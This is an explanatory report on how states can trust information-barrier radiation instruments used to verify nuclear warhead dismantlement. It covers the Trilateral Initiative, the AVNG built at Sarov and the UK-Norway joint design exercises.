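# Authenticating verification equipment in nuclear warhead dismantlement

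## Why both sides must trust the same instrument

Warhead verification means checking, under a treaty, what a state claims about its nuclear weapons. When a state agrees to dismantle a warhead, its treaty partner wants to know that the object is a real weapon, while the owner wants to keep the design secret. A radiation detector can help establish whether the object is real, but its data also reveal part of the design. Weapons laboratories and universities have tried to solve this problem with instruments that hide the measurement and display only a verdict. The verdict is only as reliable as the instrument, and each side has reason to suspect the other of tampering with it.

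The *host* is the state that owns the warhead and the building where the measurement takes place. The *inspector* is the state or international body that checks the host's declaration. (Official documents often call them the "monitored party" and the "monitoring party".) Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that in a treaty between two nuclear powers, each state is host at home and inspector abroad. A state that hides a trick in its own inspection equipment must therefore expect the same trick in the other side's equipment.

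### Counting missiles instead of warheads

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have dealt mainly with delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), negotiators considered these a fair proxy for how hard a state could strike, and they had no agreed way to inspect the warheads themselves without exposing secrets.

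New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers at 800, deployed or not, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The warhead figure was partly a bookkeeping convention, because each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspectors had radiation detectors, but the treaty allowed only simple neutron counts, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

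The count excluded stored warheads, short-range weapons and retired warheads. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 warheads each, so the ceiling applied to less than a third of either. A treaty on whole arsenals could not rely on counting missiles, because stored warheads are not attached to them, so inspectors would have to count containers and know what was in them.

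Jerome Wiesner, science adviser to President Kennedy, argued in 1961 that verification must become stricter as arsenals approach zero, because a smaller number of hidden weapons would then be enough to matter. Fifty concealed warheads would change little between states with 1,550 each, but would amount to half an arsenal if each state had a hundred. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo object in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that practice has not followed this logic. The 1991 START treaty had elaborate verification, the 2002 SORT treaty had none, and New START brought it back, although stockpiles had fallen a long way since the Cold War. This history is weak evidence against Wiesner, because all three treaties left each side with thousands of warheads, far above the level where his argument becomes important.

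No treaty now limits the US and Russian arsenals. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Washington had apparently not replied when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

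The Kremlin said the next day that both sides saw a need for quick talks. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, whether between two parties or three (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, in Russian). Daryl Kimball wrote in December that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Laboratories are thus preparing warhead inspection equipment before treaty negotiations have begun.

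### What a detector picks up

Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum, which an analyst can use to tell whether plutonium is present and how much of it is plutonium-240 relative to plutonium-239. That ratio distinguishes weapon-grade metal from the plutonium in ordinary spent reactor fuel. In their survey *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) include a weapon-grade sample that was 95.4 percent plutonium-239 and 4.5 percent plutonium-240. They favour measuring the gamma rays near 640 keV (kiloelectronvolts, a unit of energy), where shielding interferes less. Americium-241 also emits gamma rays near that energy. It builds up as plutonium-241 decays, so its share gives a clue to the metal's age.

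Gamma rays are poor for measuring plutonium mass because the metal absorbs its own. Just 2.4 mm of plutonium stops half the rays at 600 keV, so most of those that reach the detector come from near the surface. Neutrons escape more easily. A fission usually releases several at once, and an analyst who already knows the isotopic mix can estimate the mass of plutonium from how often neutrons arrive in bunches. Uranium is harder to measure. Thin shielding hides its gamma rays, and the more robust methods fire neutrons into the object and count what comes out.

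A full spectrum also reveals more than the treaty requires. Göttsche and Kirchner report that 0.3 mm of lead stops half the gamma rays at 150 keV, but that it takes 5.2 mm to do so at 600 keV. By those figures, a 2 mm sheet lets through about one percent of the lower-energy rays and about three quarters of the higher-energy ones. Anyone who has the whole spectrum can use these differences to estimate what surrounds the plutonium and how thick it is, and lead also adds X-ray peaks of its own.

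Such details could help another state build a bomb sooner, or let an adversary model the host's weapons more precisely and so weaken its deterrent. Kowitt and colleagues add that a spectrum holds so much data that nobody can easily prove it contains no secrets. Much cruder data can also reveal sensitive information. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of counting time, since an instrument that finishes quickly has probably measured a stronger source.

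The inspecting side has its own reason to avoid seeing secret warhead data. Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbid the remaining members to seek such help. If an inspector from a non-nuclear state took home a warhead's spectrum, both governments could be in breach of the treaty.

### Verdicts without data

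The usual answer is an *information barrier*, a set of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the secret data and releases only an agreed result, typically a green or red light. Kouzes, Pura and colleagues (2001) stress in *Authentication Procedures*, a US government task force paper, that the inspector should know everything about how the instrument turns data into a result but never see the data.

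The two sides must also agree on the criteria for accepting an item as a warhead. Under the *attribute method*, the item must meet declared thresholds. American programmes, often in cooperation with Russia, have proposed attributes such as the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, a minimum mass, its age, the absence of oxide and a symmetrical shape. Uranium and high explosive were added later. A threshold spares the host from declaring the true figure, but it also allows some objects that are not warheads to pass, and a lower threshold allows more of them. At least one initiative considered a threshold of 500 g of plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner think this figure may have allowed for undeclared shielding, so that real warheads would still pass. If mass and isotopic ratio were the only tests, a host could present a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium slightly above that mass as a warhead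 and keep the real one.

The *template method* compares the item's radiation signature with that of a *reference item*, which both sides already accept as a real warhead or component, instead of testing it against thresholds. The instrument doesn't have to use physics to interpret the signature, and may report only that the two items are alike. A hoax item (a fake warhead, or a real one with material removed) then has to imitate a particular weapon, which is much harder than passing a low threshold. Most zero-knowledge methods, which aim to convince the inspector that an item is genuine without revealing anything else, also use template comparisons.

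All of this depends on the reference item being a real warhead. If it is a hoax, every matching hoax passes and every real warhead fails. No measurement can confirm that it is real, because the other measurements are comparisons with it, so its credibility comes from where it was found. The standard proposal is to take it from a deployed weapon chosen at random, since a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence would be unlikely to fit some of them with dummies in case an inspector picked one. This reasoning seems sound for weapons in service but weaker for retired types, which are no longer on missiles.

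### Authentication and certification

An information barrier moves the problem of trust from the warhead to the barrier itself, and each side needs different assurances about it. *Authentication* is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the instrument works as specified and reports accurate results. *Certification* is the process by which the host gains confidence that the instrument is safe near a warhead and leaks no secrets.

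The term "authentication" causes confusion because it has several meanings. In computer security, it means confirming a user's identity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses it for checking that data are valid, and calls the check on equipment a vulnerability assessment. Göttsche and Kirchner use it for the test of the warhead. This report applies it only to the instrument.

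In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They call this asymmetry only apparent, because either party can veto the design. It still limits which checks are practical, because the host will refuse any that put a secret at risk, even if they would reassure the inspector. Kouzes and colleagues also expect the cost of authentication to rise faster than the inspector's confidence, which never reaches 100 percent however much is spent.

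### Who builds it, and who touches it last

If the host supplies the instrument, the secrets are fairly safe, but the host may have rigged it. The inspector's main worry is a *hidden trigger*, an undeclared feature that makes the instrument give false readings only under conditions its maker chose. Tolk, who calls this a "hidden switch", warns that performance testing will not find one, because the rigged instrument works correctly throughout the test.

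If the inspector supplies the instrument, the fears change places. The device might store the spectrum, transmit it by radio, or leak it through something as innocent as the length of a measurement. So the host insists on examining it first, perhaps in private and with the cover off, and Vavrek and colleagues call that examination a prime opportunity for tampering. (New START gave the host this kind of access to the inspector's detectors, although the inspector was present when the host opened them.)

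Buying a commercial product from a third party does not solve the dilemma. Brotz argues that equipment counts as host-provided or inspector-provided according to who last had sole control of it, wherever it came from. An off-the-shelf detector left overnight in the host's storeroom would therefore count as host-provided.

The last-access problem arises because the host and the inspector each want a final private look at the instrument, to be sure that the other has added nothing since certification. As MacArthur and colleagues put it, they "can't both have it last". Joint design helps, since each side then knows what the instrument ought to contain, but the instrument still has to be stored somewhere between uses.

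How much this matters depends on what one assumes about the host. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, officially and unofficially. Vavrek and colleagues assume a host with the resources of a whole state, physical access while the inspector is away, and a motive to build up a secret stockpile, and they expect it to defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. It is better to design for the harsher assumption, since an honest host would comply without any inspection. But a host that can defeat seals makes part of the *chain of custody* unreliable. These seals, cameras and procedures, which show whether anyone has had access to an item or instrument, do much to make the last-access problem manageable in practice. The design should be just as cautious about the inspector, which may also be a state with a weapons programme and skilled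 engineers, and which could learn valuable information.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a host declares a hundred warheads of one type for dismantlement, with their serial numbers and locations. The host can cheat by leaving warheads off the list, which instruments cannot detect because they measure only the items the host presents. The measurement has to detect a second kind of cheating, in which the host lists hoax items and keeps the real weapons.

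If the parties choose the template method, the inspector picks a deployed missile at random, and the host's crew removes a warhead from it to serve as the reference item. The host could swap the warhead for a fake on the way to the measuring room, so the inspector wants seals on the container and cameras along the route. The host then has to worry that the cameras will also record the weapons site's layout and routines, which are sensitive.

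Whoever builds the instrument has the first chance to hide something inside it. The host's technicians then certify it, checking for concealed memory or a transmitter. If they do this alone, they could install a hidden trigger. When the inspector returns, both sides test the instrument on a harmless source of known composition. A rigged instrument would still pass, because its trigger might be something absent from the test, such as a later date or some feature of the hoax item's radiation.

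The host measures the reference item and then brings in the first declared warhead, sealed in its container. Extra shielding or an added radiation source could distort the reading. An instrument built to spy could also leak information through radio emissions, signals on its cables or sound, and Tolk wants the host to test for all three beforehand.

The instrument shows its result as a green or red light. Green means that the item matched or that the host's trigger produced a false match. Red means that the host cheated or the instrument failed, and the parties cannot check the data to find out which because the data are secret. An honest host has as much to lose from a false red as the inspector has from a false green. The parties also have to fix the criteria in advance, because an inspector who could adjust them and repeat the measurement could use the results to narrow down the secret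 values.

After the measurement, the host could still swap the warhead on its way to the dismantlement hall. The instrument has now measured a secret object and may hold traces of the data. According to Tolk, the inspector can no longer choose to have it taken apart and examined in a trusted laboratory. The inspector has to decide whether to trust the green light based on what it knew about the instrument before the warhead came in and on the seals that have been on the instrument since.

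## Host-built instruments: the Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 IAEA director-general Hans Blix launched the Trilateral Initiative, in which the agency worked with the United States and Russia on ways to verify plutonium from their weapons programmes. Cliff and colleagues count nearly 200 meetings over the next six years. The three parties never concluded an agreement, but their experts worked out how to put an information barrier around ordinary IAEA measuring equipment, and American and Russian laboratories built working examples. Each time the host assembled the instrument, so the inspector had to decide whether to trust equipment the other side had built.

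### What the IAEA was to verify

By the mid-1990s both governments had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that they no longer needed for weapons. They could already open such material to the IAEA under "voluntary offer" agreements, but a state could withdraw the material at any time, the agency inspected only when it had resources to spare, and its usual instruments would have shown classified data to the inspectors. Under the Initiative a state would still choose what to submit, but it could not take the material back.

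The parties then had to decide when inspection should begin. Waiting until the owner had reprocessed the material and nothing about it was secret would have meant long delays and high costs. The working group thought that too many secrets would be at risk if inspectors started when a crew took the warhead off its missile, or if they confirmed that an item had the properties of a particular warhead model. It chose to accept plutonium in its classified forms without trying to establish that the items were warheads or warhead parts.

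That decision limits the Initiative's lessons for dismantlement, but the problem of trusting the instrument is the same as with a whole warhead, because in both cases the data are secret and the host has the same chances to tamper.

The experts found that none of the IAEA's existing methods were safe to use with the raw data visible, so they chose to verify attributes behind an information barrier. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three attributes: plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. In 2001 the parties had not yet set the mass threshold, which they expected to vary between inventories.

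Calibration was also difficult. Inspectors normally calibrate an instrument with independently checked samples from the stock it will measure. Here, an independent check would have revealed classified information, so the inspectors could use only unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the real items. The experts had to choose measurement methods that would still give correct results when calibrated this way.

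### Inside the barrier

Langner and colleagues describe the specification that American, Russian and IAEA experts provisionally agreed on for an instrument called AVNG. The name abbreviates a longer title about attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. White (2012) reports in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that the American demonstration machines had much the same layout.

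During a measurement, the container sits inside a shielded enclosure, where a high-purity germanium detector records the gamma-ray spectrum and a neutron multiplicity counter records neutrons that arrive in bunches. In the American machines, a mechanical iris in front of the germanium detector kept the gamma count rate constant whatever the source, which should also hide one clue to the source's strength from an observer.

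Each detector feeds its own analyser, a small computer that handles only that detector's data. The computers have no hard drives, and their programs are stored on read-only memory chips. Secret data go only into volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The specification calls for both detectors to measure at the same time if possible. The mass calculation needs both sets of data, so taking the measurements in turn would mean holding secret results for longer.

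Another computer combines the results and compares them with the thresholds. The yes-or-no answer for each attribute passes through a *data barrier*, which lets only the permitted signal through, and only in one direction. A red or green light outside shows the answer.

The operator has very little to do because simple switches, or sensors that recognise the type of container, select the measurement. On start-up, the machine must run a gamma calibration, take a background reading and test the neutron counter with californium-252 before it can measure an item. Shielding around the cabinets and cables blocks radio signals in both directions, so data cannot leak out and nobody can send in a covert command.

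The instrument has two modes. In *open mode*, which is for unclassified samples, inspectors can attach a monitor or printer and look at the spectra and calculated values. In *secure mode*, the default, nobody can attach an output device and only the lights work. A separate unit called the security watchdog monitors the doors and mode switches and controls the power. If someone opens the enclosure during a secure measurement, the watchdog cuts power to the whole system, which erases the secret data from memory. It will not restore power until the machine has left the secure state and a waiting period has passed. MacArthur and colleagues include among their general design principles that an instrument should hold no secrets when it is switched off.

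The watchdog is connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the analysers receive no signal indicating whether the container is secret. Langner and colleagues offer this as reassurance to inspectors that the machine should behave the same way in secure mode as it did in the open tests. The separation makes a hidden trigger harder to build, but the analysers still receive the radiation, which could itself act as the trigger.

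### The demonstrations at Los Alamos

American experts showed the first prototype to Russian and IAEA visitors at Los Alamos National Laboratory in June 1999. It measured the three agreed attributes one after another. White notes that the builders mixed technical approaches to provoke discussion. The neutron analyser ran standard IAEA software on a Windows desktop computer, while the gamma analyser was a tiny machine with minimal software. The United States had not certified the prototype for sensitive items, and nobody had authenticated it.

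The second machine was shown at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD), held at Los Alamos on 14–17 August 2000. The demonstration was formally outside the Initiative but involved many of the same people. *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999) set out the planners' two aims: to show the Russian delegation that an instrument could measure classified components without revealing secrets, and to convince the delegation that an inspector could fully authenticate such an instrument.

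This time the machine checked six attributes at once, in about an hour. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the machine measured a pit, the plutonium core of a weapon, on 16 August while Russian officials watched. In *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*, Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong Sylvester of Los Alamos describe this as the only such measurement ever performed.

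A separate paper also titled *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* lists the closing steps. The Russians chose one sample for their American hosts to measure again, and picked plutonium oxide, which ought to fail the test for absence of oxide. The Americans then showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down. They invited the Russians to examine the machine up close only after switching it off and securing it.

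The table compares the attributes in the two demonstrations with those for the finished AVNG and for the instrument that the United States expected Russia to build for a plutonium store at Mayak. White supplies the details for all but the Mayak instrument.

| Attribute | Test | 1999 prototype | FMTTD, 2000 | Planned for Mayak, 2001 | AVNG, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Detected or not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
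| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 (Mayak: weapon-grade) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass | Above a threshold | Yes | Yes, 500 g | Yes | Yes |
| Absence of oxide | Metal, not oxide | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Time since chemical separation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry | Within 15 percent of symmetrical about an axis | No | Yes | No | No |

The FMTTD achieved its first aim, protecting classified information. The United States certified the machine and exposed a real weapon component to it in front of foreign officials, which no laboratory would have allowed if its security staff had doubted the barrier. There is much less evidence that it achieved its second aim, letting the visitors authenticate the equipment. The builders documented the machine as if Russia were going to authenticate it, but the visitors saw a set of lights, chose one repeat measurement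 and looked over the hardware afterwards, none of which would reliably have exposed a hidden trigger.

### Why the host gained more than the inspector

Certification is easier than authentication because secrets could escape by only a few routes, most of them physical, and the host can block each one. The host also owns the building and can keep the machine there. The inspector's obvious test would be to compare the light with the data behind it, but the barrier exists to keep the inspector from seeing that data.

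MacArthur and colleagues note that the barrier protecting the host's secrets also prevents the inspector from seeing anything that could confirm the host's declaration. They class the FMTTD as a host-driven design, in which the host designs, builds and certifies the machine and the inspector then gets an often very limited chance to authenticate it. Nicholas and colleagues summarized the state of the work around 2010 for American specialists, reporting that measurement was done, a toolkit existed for certification, and authentication was the main remaining effort.

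Langner and colleagues report that the two American prototypes also had intermittent faults, unrelated to cheating, that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where diagnostic information was available. The builders spent a great deal of time looking for the causes. To an outside observer, a fault that occurs only in secure mode looks just like a hidden trigger. If the builders struggled to trace an accidental fault, a visiting inspector would have little hope of finding one that someone had deliberately hidden.

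Their proposed remedy was to give the host a private display of error codes, fed through a one-way data barrier so that the host could not use it to tamper. This would make repairs easier, but the host would then know more than the inspector about how the instrument behaved during a secret measurement. An electronic pulse generator helps the inspector more directly. It can imitate a detector's output, so the inspector can test the rest of the system without using plutonium samples that the host controls. As MacArthur and colleagues point out, this leaves the detectors untested. It also can find a trigger only if the inspector happens to generate the signal that activates it.

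### The store at Mayak and the rules for its instruments

While the Initiative was under way, the US Defense Department was paying for a storage facility at Mayak, in Russia, for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. The two countries were negotiating how American inspectors would monitor it. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) describes three sets of equipment that Russia would build. A recording device would check every arriving canister for plutonium with weapon-grade isotopics. An attribute measurement system would examine a statistical sample more closely, also checking mass and the absence of oxide. Cameras, seals and radiation sensors would monitor the canisters between visits. By June 2001, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*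 (2001) had designated a design for the site.

Sampling raised the question of how much undetected loss the inspectors could tolerate. The Trilateral working group never formally adopted a figure, but it planned around one percent of the monitored stock because it thought removing that much could signal a strategic change. At a full Mayak store, one percent would be half a ton.

The prospect of inspecting Russian-built equipment pushed Washington to define what an inspector should demand. The Energy and Defense Departments had set up a joint Information Barrier Working Group in January 1999 and added an Authentication Task Force in September 2000, according to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which led the authentication team for Mayak, turned this work into design rules.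 *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) summarizes these rules, and Geelhood and colleagues describe them at greater length.

The rules on software are the strictest. The inspector must receive all the source code (the human-readable form of the program), along with the compiler and the instructions for turning it into machine code. The inspector then rebuilds the program and checks that the result is identical to what is on the instrument's chips. Without that match, reading the source code gives no assurance about the instrument itself. Geelhood and colleagues think program chips are an especially likely place for a hidden trigger.

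Documentation has to cover every part, since inspectors must otherwise take undocumented components apart to learn what they do, which is very expensive. The hardware should consist of simple, identical modules with a layout that is easy to examine by eye. Designers should disable unused connectors and avoid hand-wired boards. Because someone must later show that each extra function is harmless, designers should also do without an operating system if they can, and may have to choose an older processor over a faster one full of unnecessary features.

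Above all, the people responsible for authentication have to join the design team at the start, because a convenient purchase early on can make the finished machine impossible to check. A later instrument, built by US laboratories between 2005 and 2008, shows how this happens. The laboratories used commercial parts wherever possible because they thought nobody was likely to have tampered with mass-market products. The instrument ran Windows, and a custom script operated the analysis programs by imitating a keyboard and mouse. White concludes that commercial equipment made the instrument easier to build but harder to authenticate.

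Geelhood and colleagues maintain that complete openness is the only way to authenticate an instrument. They add that if the inspector cannot establish that the instrument is credible, it would be much cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the canister. That seems right, because an instrument that the inspector has to take on trust costs money and only replaces one unverified statement by the host with another.

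Even with full compliance with the rules, an inspector can study the drawings, rebuild the code and dismantle a duplicate at home, but the duplicate is not the machine that measures the plutonium. Kouzes and Fuller suggest random selection among copies, perhaps their most powerful tool, to link the duplicate to the machine used for the measurement.

### The end of the Initiative

In September 2002 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the IAEA's general conference that the preparatory work was largely complete. By then the Bush and Putin administrations had both decided to stop. Cliff and colleagues trace the failure mostly to politics. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole pits while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the agency, Mikhail Ryzhov,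 could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement. A separate US-Russian deal on plutonium disposal, signed in 2000, had also drawn political attention away from the initiative.

The working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the task. This is hard to reconcile with the questions it left open. It had no agreed procedure for a failed measurement, and a failure would cast doubt on every item still waiting. It also had not settled how the IAEA would know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. One option was for the agency to build the system and the states to review it, which might take 18 months. The group preferred to have the states build several copies, with the agency taking a sample away for examination and sealing the rest.

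The Initiative's final report was still confidential in 2010. Rockwood and Shea argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the Initiative's model verification agreement could still serve as the basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states.

### The AVNG at Sarov

Work on the AVNG continued after the negotiations ended. All three parties took part in the initial design. According to Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, the United States then paid for the instrument, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, built it. The Russian engineers put the detectors in what was essentially a shielded room, instead of the shielded boxes used in the American machines, and relied more on software to control access to the data. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, found the Russian barrier otherwise similar to the American ones and thought this was because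 both countries considered the same information secret.

VNIIEF certified the AVNG and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes what the designers did for the inspector's benefit. The instrument had an open mode and a secure mode, and it divided the work between two computers. The control computer received the signals from the door switches and the sensors that identified the container, so it held the information about whether the item was secret. The measurement computer received none of these signals and performed the same operations on every item. Data could pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer. This separation is stronger than the one in the 2001 specification. However, the results apparently still had to pass through the control computer to reach the lights, so an inspector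 would want to examine that computer with particular care.

The custom electronics consisted of standard modules, each with one clear function, and the software ran on eCos, a simple operating system with published source code. American experts had followed the project from concept to testing and recognised every component.

The test samples had their own chain of custody. Technicians at Mayak made plutonium reference materials of known mass and composition, and a Russian physics institute measured them by three methods, including calorimetry, which measures the heat a sample gives off. American specialists checked the data analysis. The institute then sealed the samples in containers for the journey to Sarov, and the participants verified the seals during the demonstration.

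The Americans followed the three days of measurements from a conference room in an open part of the site. They had a telephone line to the secure area, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work with Russian experts on hand to answer questions. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They once telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which reference sample came next, and once had the operators run the calibration with an empty container instead of the one holding the radioactive sources. The displays matched these requests.

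These checks are good evidence that the observers saw real measurements of the items they had chosen. They provide little evidence of whether there was a hidden trigger, because every item was a known, unclassified sample or a calibration container. Luke accepts that joint measurements on plutonium standards were not an ideal form of authentication.

Several of the Los Alamos scientists who worked on the AVNG decline to call it a full joint development. MacArthur and colleagues write that it "partially demonstrated" the method and explored some of the issues. The design work was shared successfully because it consisted mostly of discussion and work on paper, but construction was hard to share. MacArthur (2011), in *Joint Development*, observes that when one party supplies the instrument, the other can at best watch, build or receive an identical copy, or choose among parts. He writes that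 joint development helps an inspector answer "Could it work?", because the inspector knows the design well enough to judge it, but does not answer "Is it working?" for the particular machine on the day it is used. He warns that familiarity with the design may create a false sense of security.

There were practical reasons for leaving construction to Russia. Luke explains that equipment in a nuclear facility has to meet the host's own safety, health and security rules, which are separate from the treaty, and he expects the host to supply the instrument even when the design is shared. The cooperation was slow. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and spoke every month, but eight years passed between the published specification and the demonstration, and high turnover on the project caused delays.

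The experts originally wanted an instrument that could be used at Mayak. Instead, the AVNG measured reference samples in a laboratory, and the American machine of 2000 measured one American pit. None of these systems has checked a declared warhead under a treaty, because no treaty has yet required an inspector to look inside the container.

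## Joint design: the UK-Norway information barrier

American and Russian experts designed the AVNG together, but only one side built it. In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together, and each country then built a copy. No nuclear-armed state had worked with a non-nuclear one on warhead dismantlement before. The project remains the fullest attempt to give inspectors confidence in an instrument by involving them in its design.

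### What the treaty let them share

At the 2005 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, the British government offered to work with other countries on verifying disarmament. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) date the first contacts to late 2006. Early the next year, four Norwegian institutes met the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), Britain's weapons laboratory. VERTIC, a London non-governmental organisation working on treaty verification, joined as an independent observer.

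The Norwegian researchers wanted to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could make another state's disarmament more credible. Article VI of the treaty obliges all members to pursue disarmament, and many governments might not accept a check carried out only by nuclear powers. The participants came to see the involvement of non-nuclear states as vital to international trust in the outcome. The British also found that the Norwegians challenged some of their long-standing opinions.

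Because the treaty bans helping other states towards a bomb, the teams exchanged only unclassified information and invented a generic weapons site for their exercises, made up of simple elements that any such complex might contain. They held the first exercises in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear power. In place of plutonium they used cobalt-60, a common industrial radiation source. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, this allowed both teams to discuss every technical problem freely.

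Under these precautions, AWE's staff could know what radiation a warhead emits, but the Norwegians could not and were not allowed to ask. A Norwegian engineer could therefore check every circuit and line of code and still be unable to judge how well the device would work on a real weapon.

### The cobalt-60 detector

AWE built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built the other from the same agreed design. Each had a germanium gamma-ray detector connected to an electronic unit. The unit recorded the energies of the gamma rays and ran custom software to check whether they matched the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant there was too little of it or none. The unit then deleted everything it had recorded.

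According to Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, the barrier was designed to be as simple as possible, robust, cheap, portable and easy to operate, with modules built from parts anyone could buy. It ran on batteries. Unlike the AVNG, it had no neutron counter, so it could not estimate mass in the same way.

The modules were the main aid to authentication. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module with another copy, then examine the removed one for alterations. After the measurement, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the data. This exception protects the host's secrets, but the excluded module is an obvious place for a hidden trigger because it converts the spectrum into a red or green light.

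### Torland and Luvania

The exercises were based on an imaginary treaty. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power with ten remaining "Odin" gravity bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state. Torland had invited Luvania to watch it dismantle one of the bombs. British inspectors toured the mock weapons site in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. The mock-up represented a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb, with a cobalt-60 source in place of the pit.

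The host supplied all the equipment in the high-security area. Its staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors supervised. *Semiannual Technical Summary* (Mykkeltveit 2012) includes a photograph of a host technician operating the barrier as an inspector looks on. The teams used the barrier on the container that supposedly held the bomb and, after each stage of dismantlement, on the container that supposedly held the pit. They checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors to make sure nobody had used them to remove radioactive material.

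The barrier showed a green light all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared items had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed no secrets.

The exercise was a limited test of the barrier. Every container the barrier measured held the cobalt source, so the exercise did not test whether it would reject a fake. Cobalt-60 is also easy to recognise, because it emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, whereas plutonium emits many that lie close together. Most importantly, the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment, as the script assumed that both sides had already approved it. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge this, and add that none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb.

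The work on seals was more realistic. The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors added their own glitter in an adhesive, which gave each seal a random pattern and let them check whether the host had swapped it. They photographed the patterns and later flicked between old and new pictures on their own computer to look for differences. The comparison worked very well, although some seals peeled off the painted walls. The same technique could protect the casing of an information barrier between inspections, but the partners thought it adequate only for short periods, because the host could exploit any weakness given time.

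### A less helpful host

In the December 2010 exercise, the two countries took their real-life roles. Britain hosted, in an AWE building that was not used in dismantling British warheads, and Norway sent the inspectors. The organisers thought the earlier exercises had treated security too lightly, so they told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

The hosts refused to hand over building plans or discuss how the weapon container was made, so the inspectors could not judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it, or how the hosts might falsify the measurement. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors never found a suitable plan for using the barrier.

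The negotiations produced a rule that the host supplies and operates the equipment, and in return the inspector may select items at random and inspect them. The rule appears in the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), a set of slides for a treaty meeting in Vienna. The slides seem to present it as the host's answer to a request to bring in equipment for a trial of seals, and the teams tried it only on seals. The inspectors picked some at random, the host's staff attached them, and the inspectors checked that they were secure. The rule would suit the information barrier equally well, since the host had supplied and operated the barrier in 2009 and its modules were easy to swap and examine, but in 2010 the barrier was only discussed.

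According to the slides, random selection "went some way" towards making up for the host's control of supply. The host's staff did the work and the inspectors checked it afterwards, which was awkward, and the arrangements for moving equipment and data were unsatisfactory. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results.

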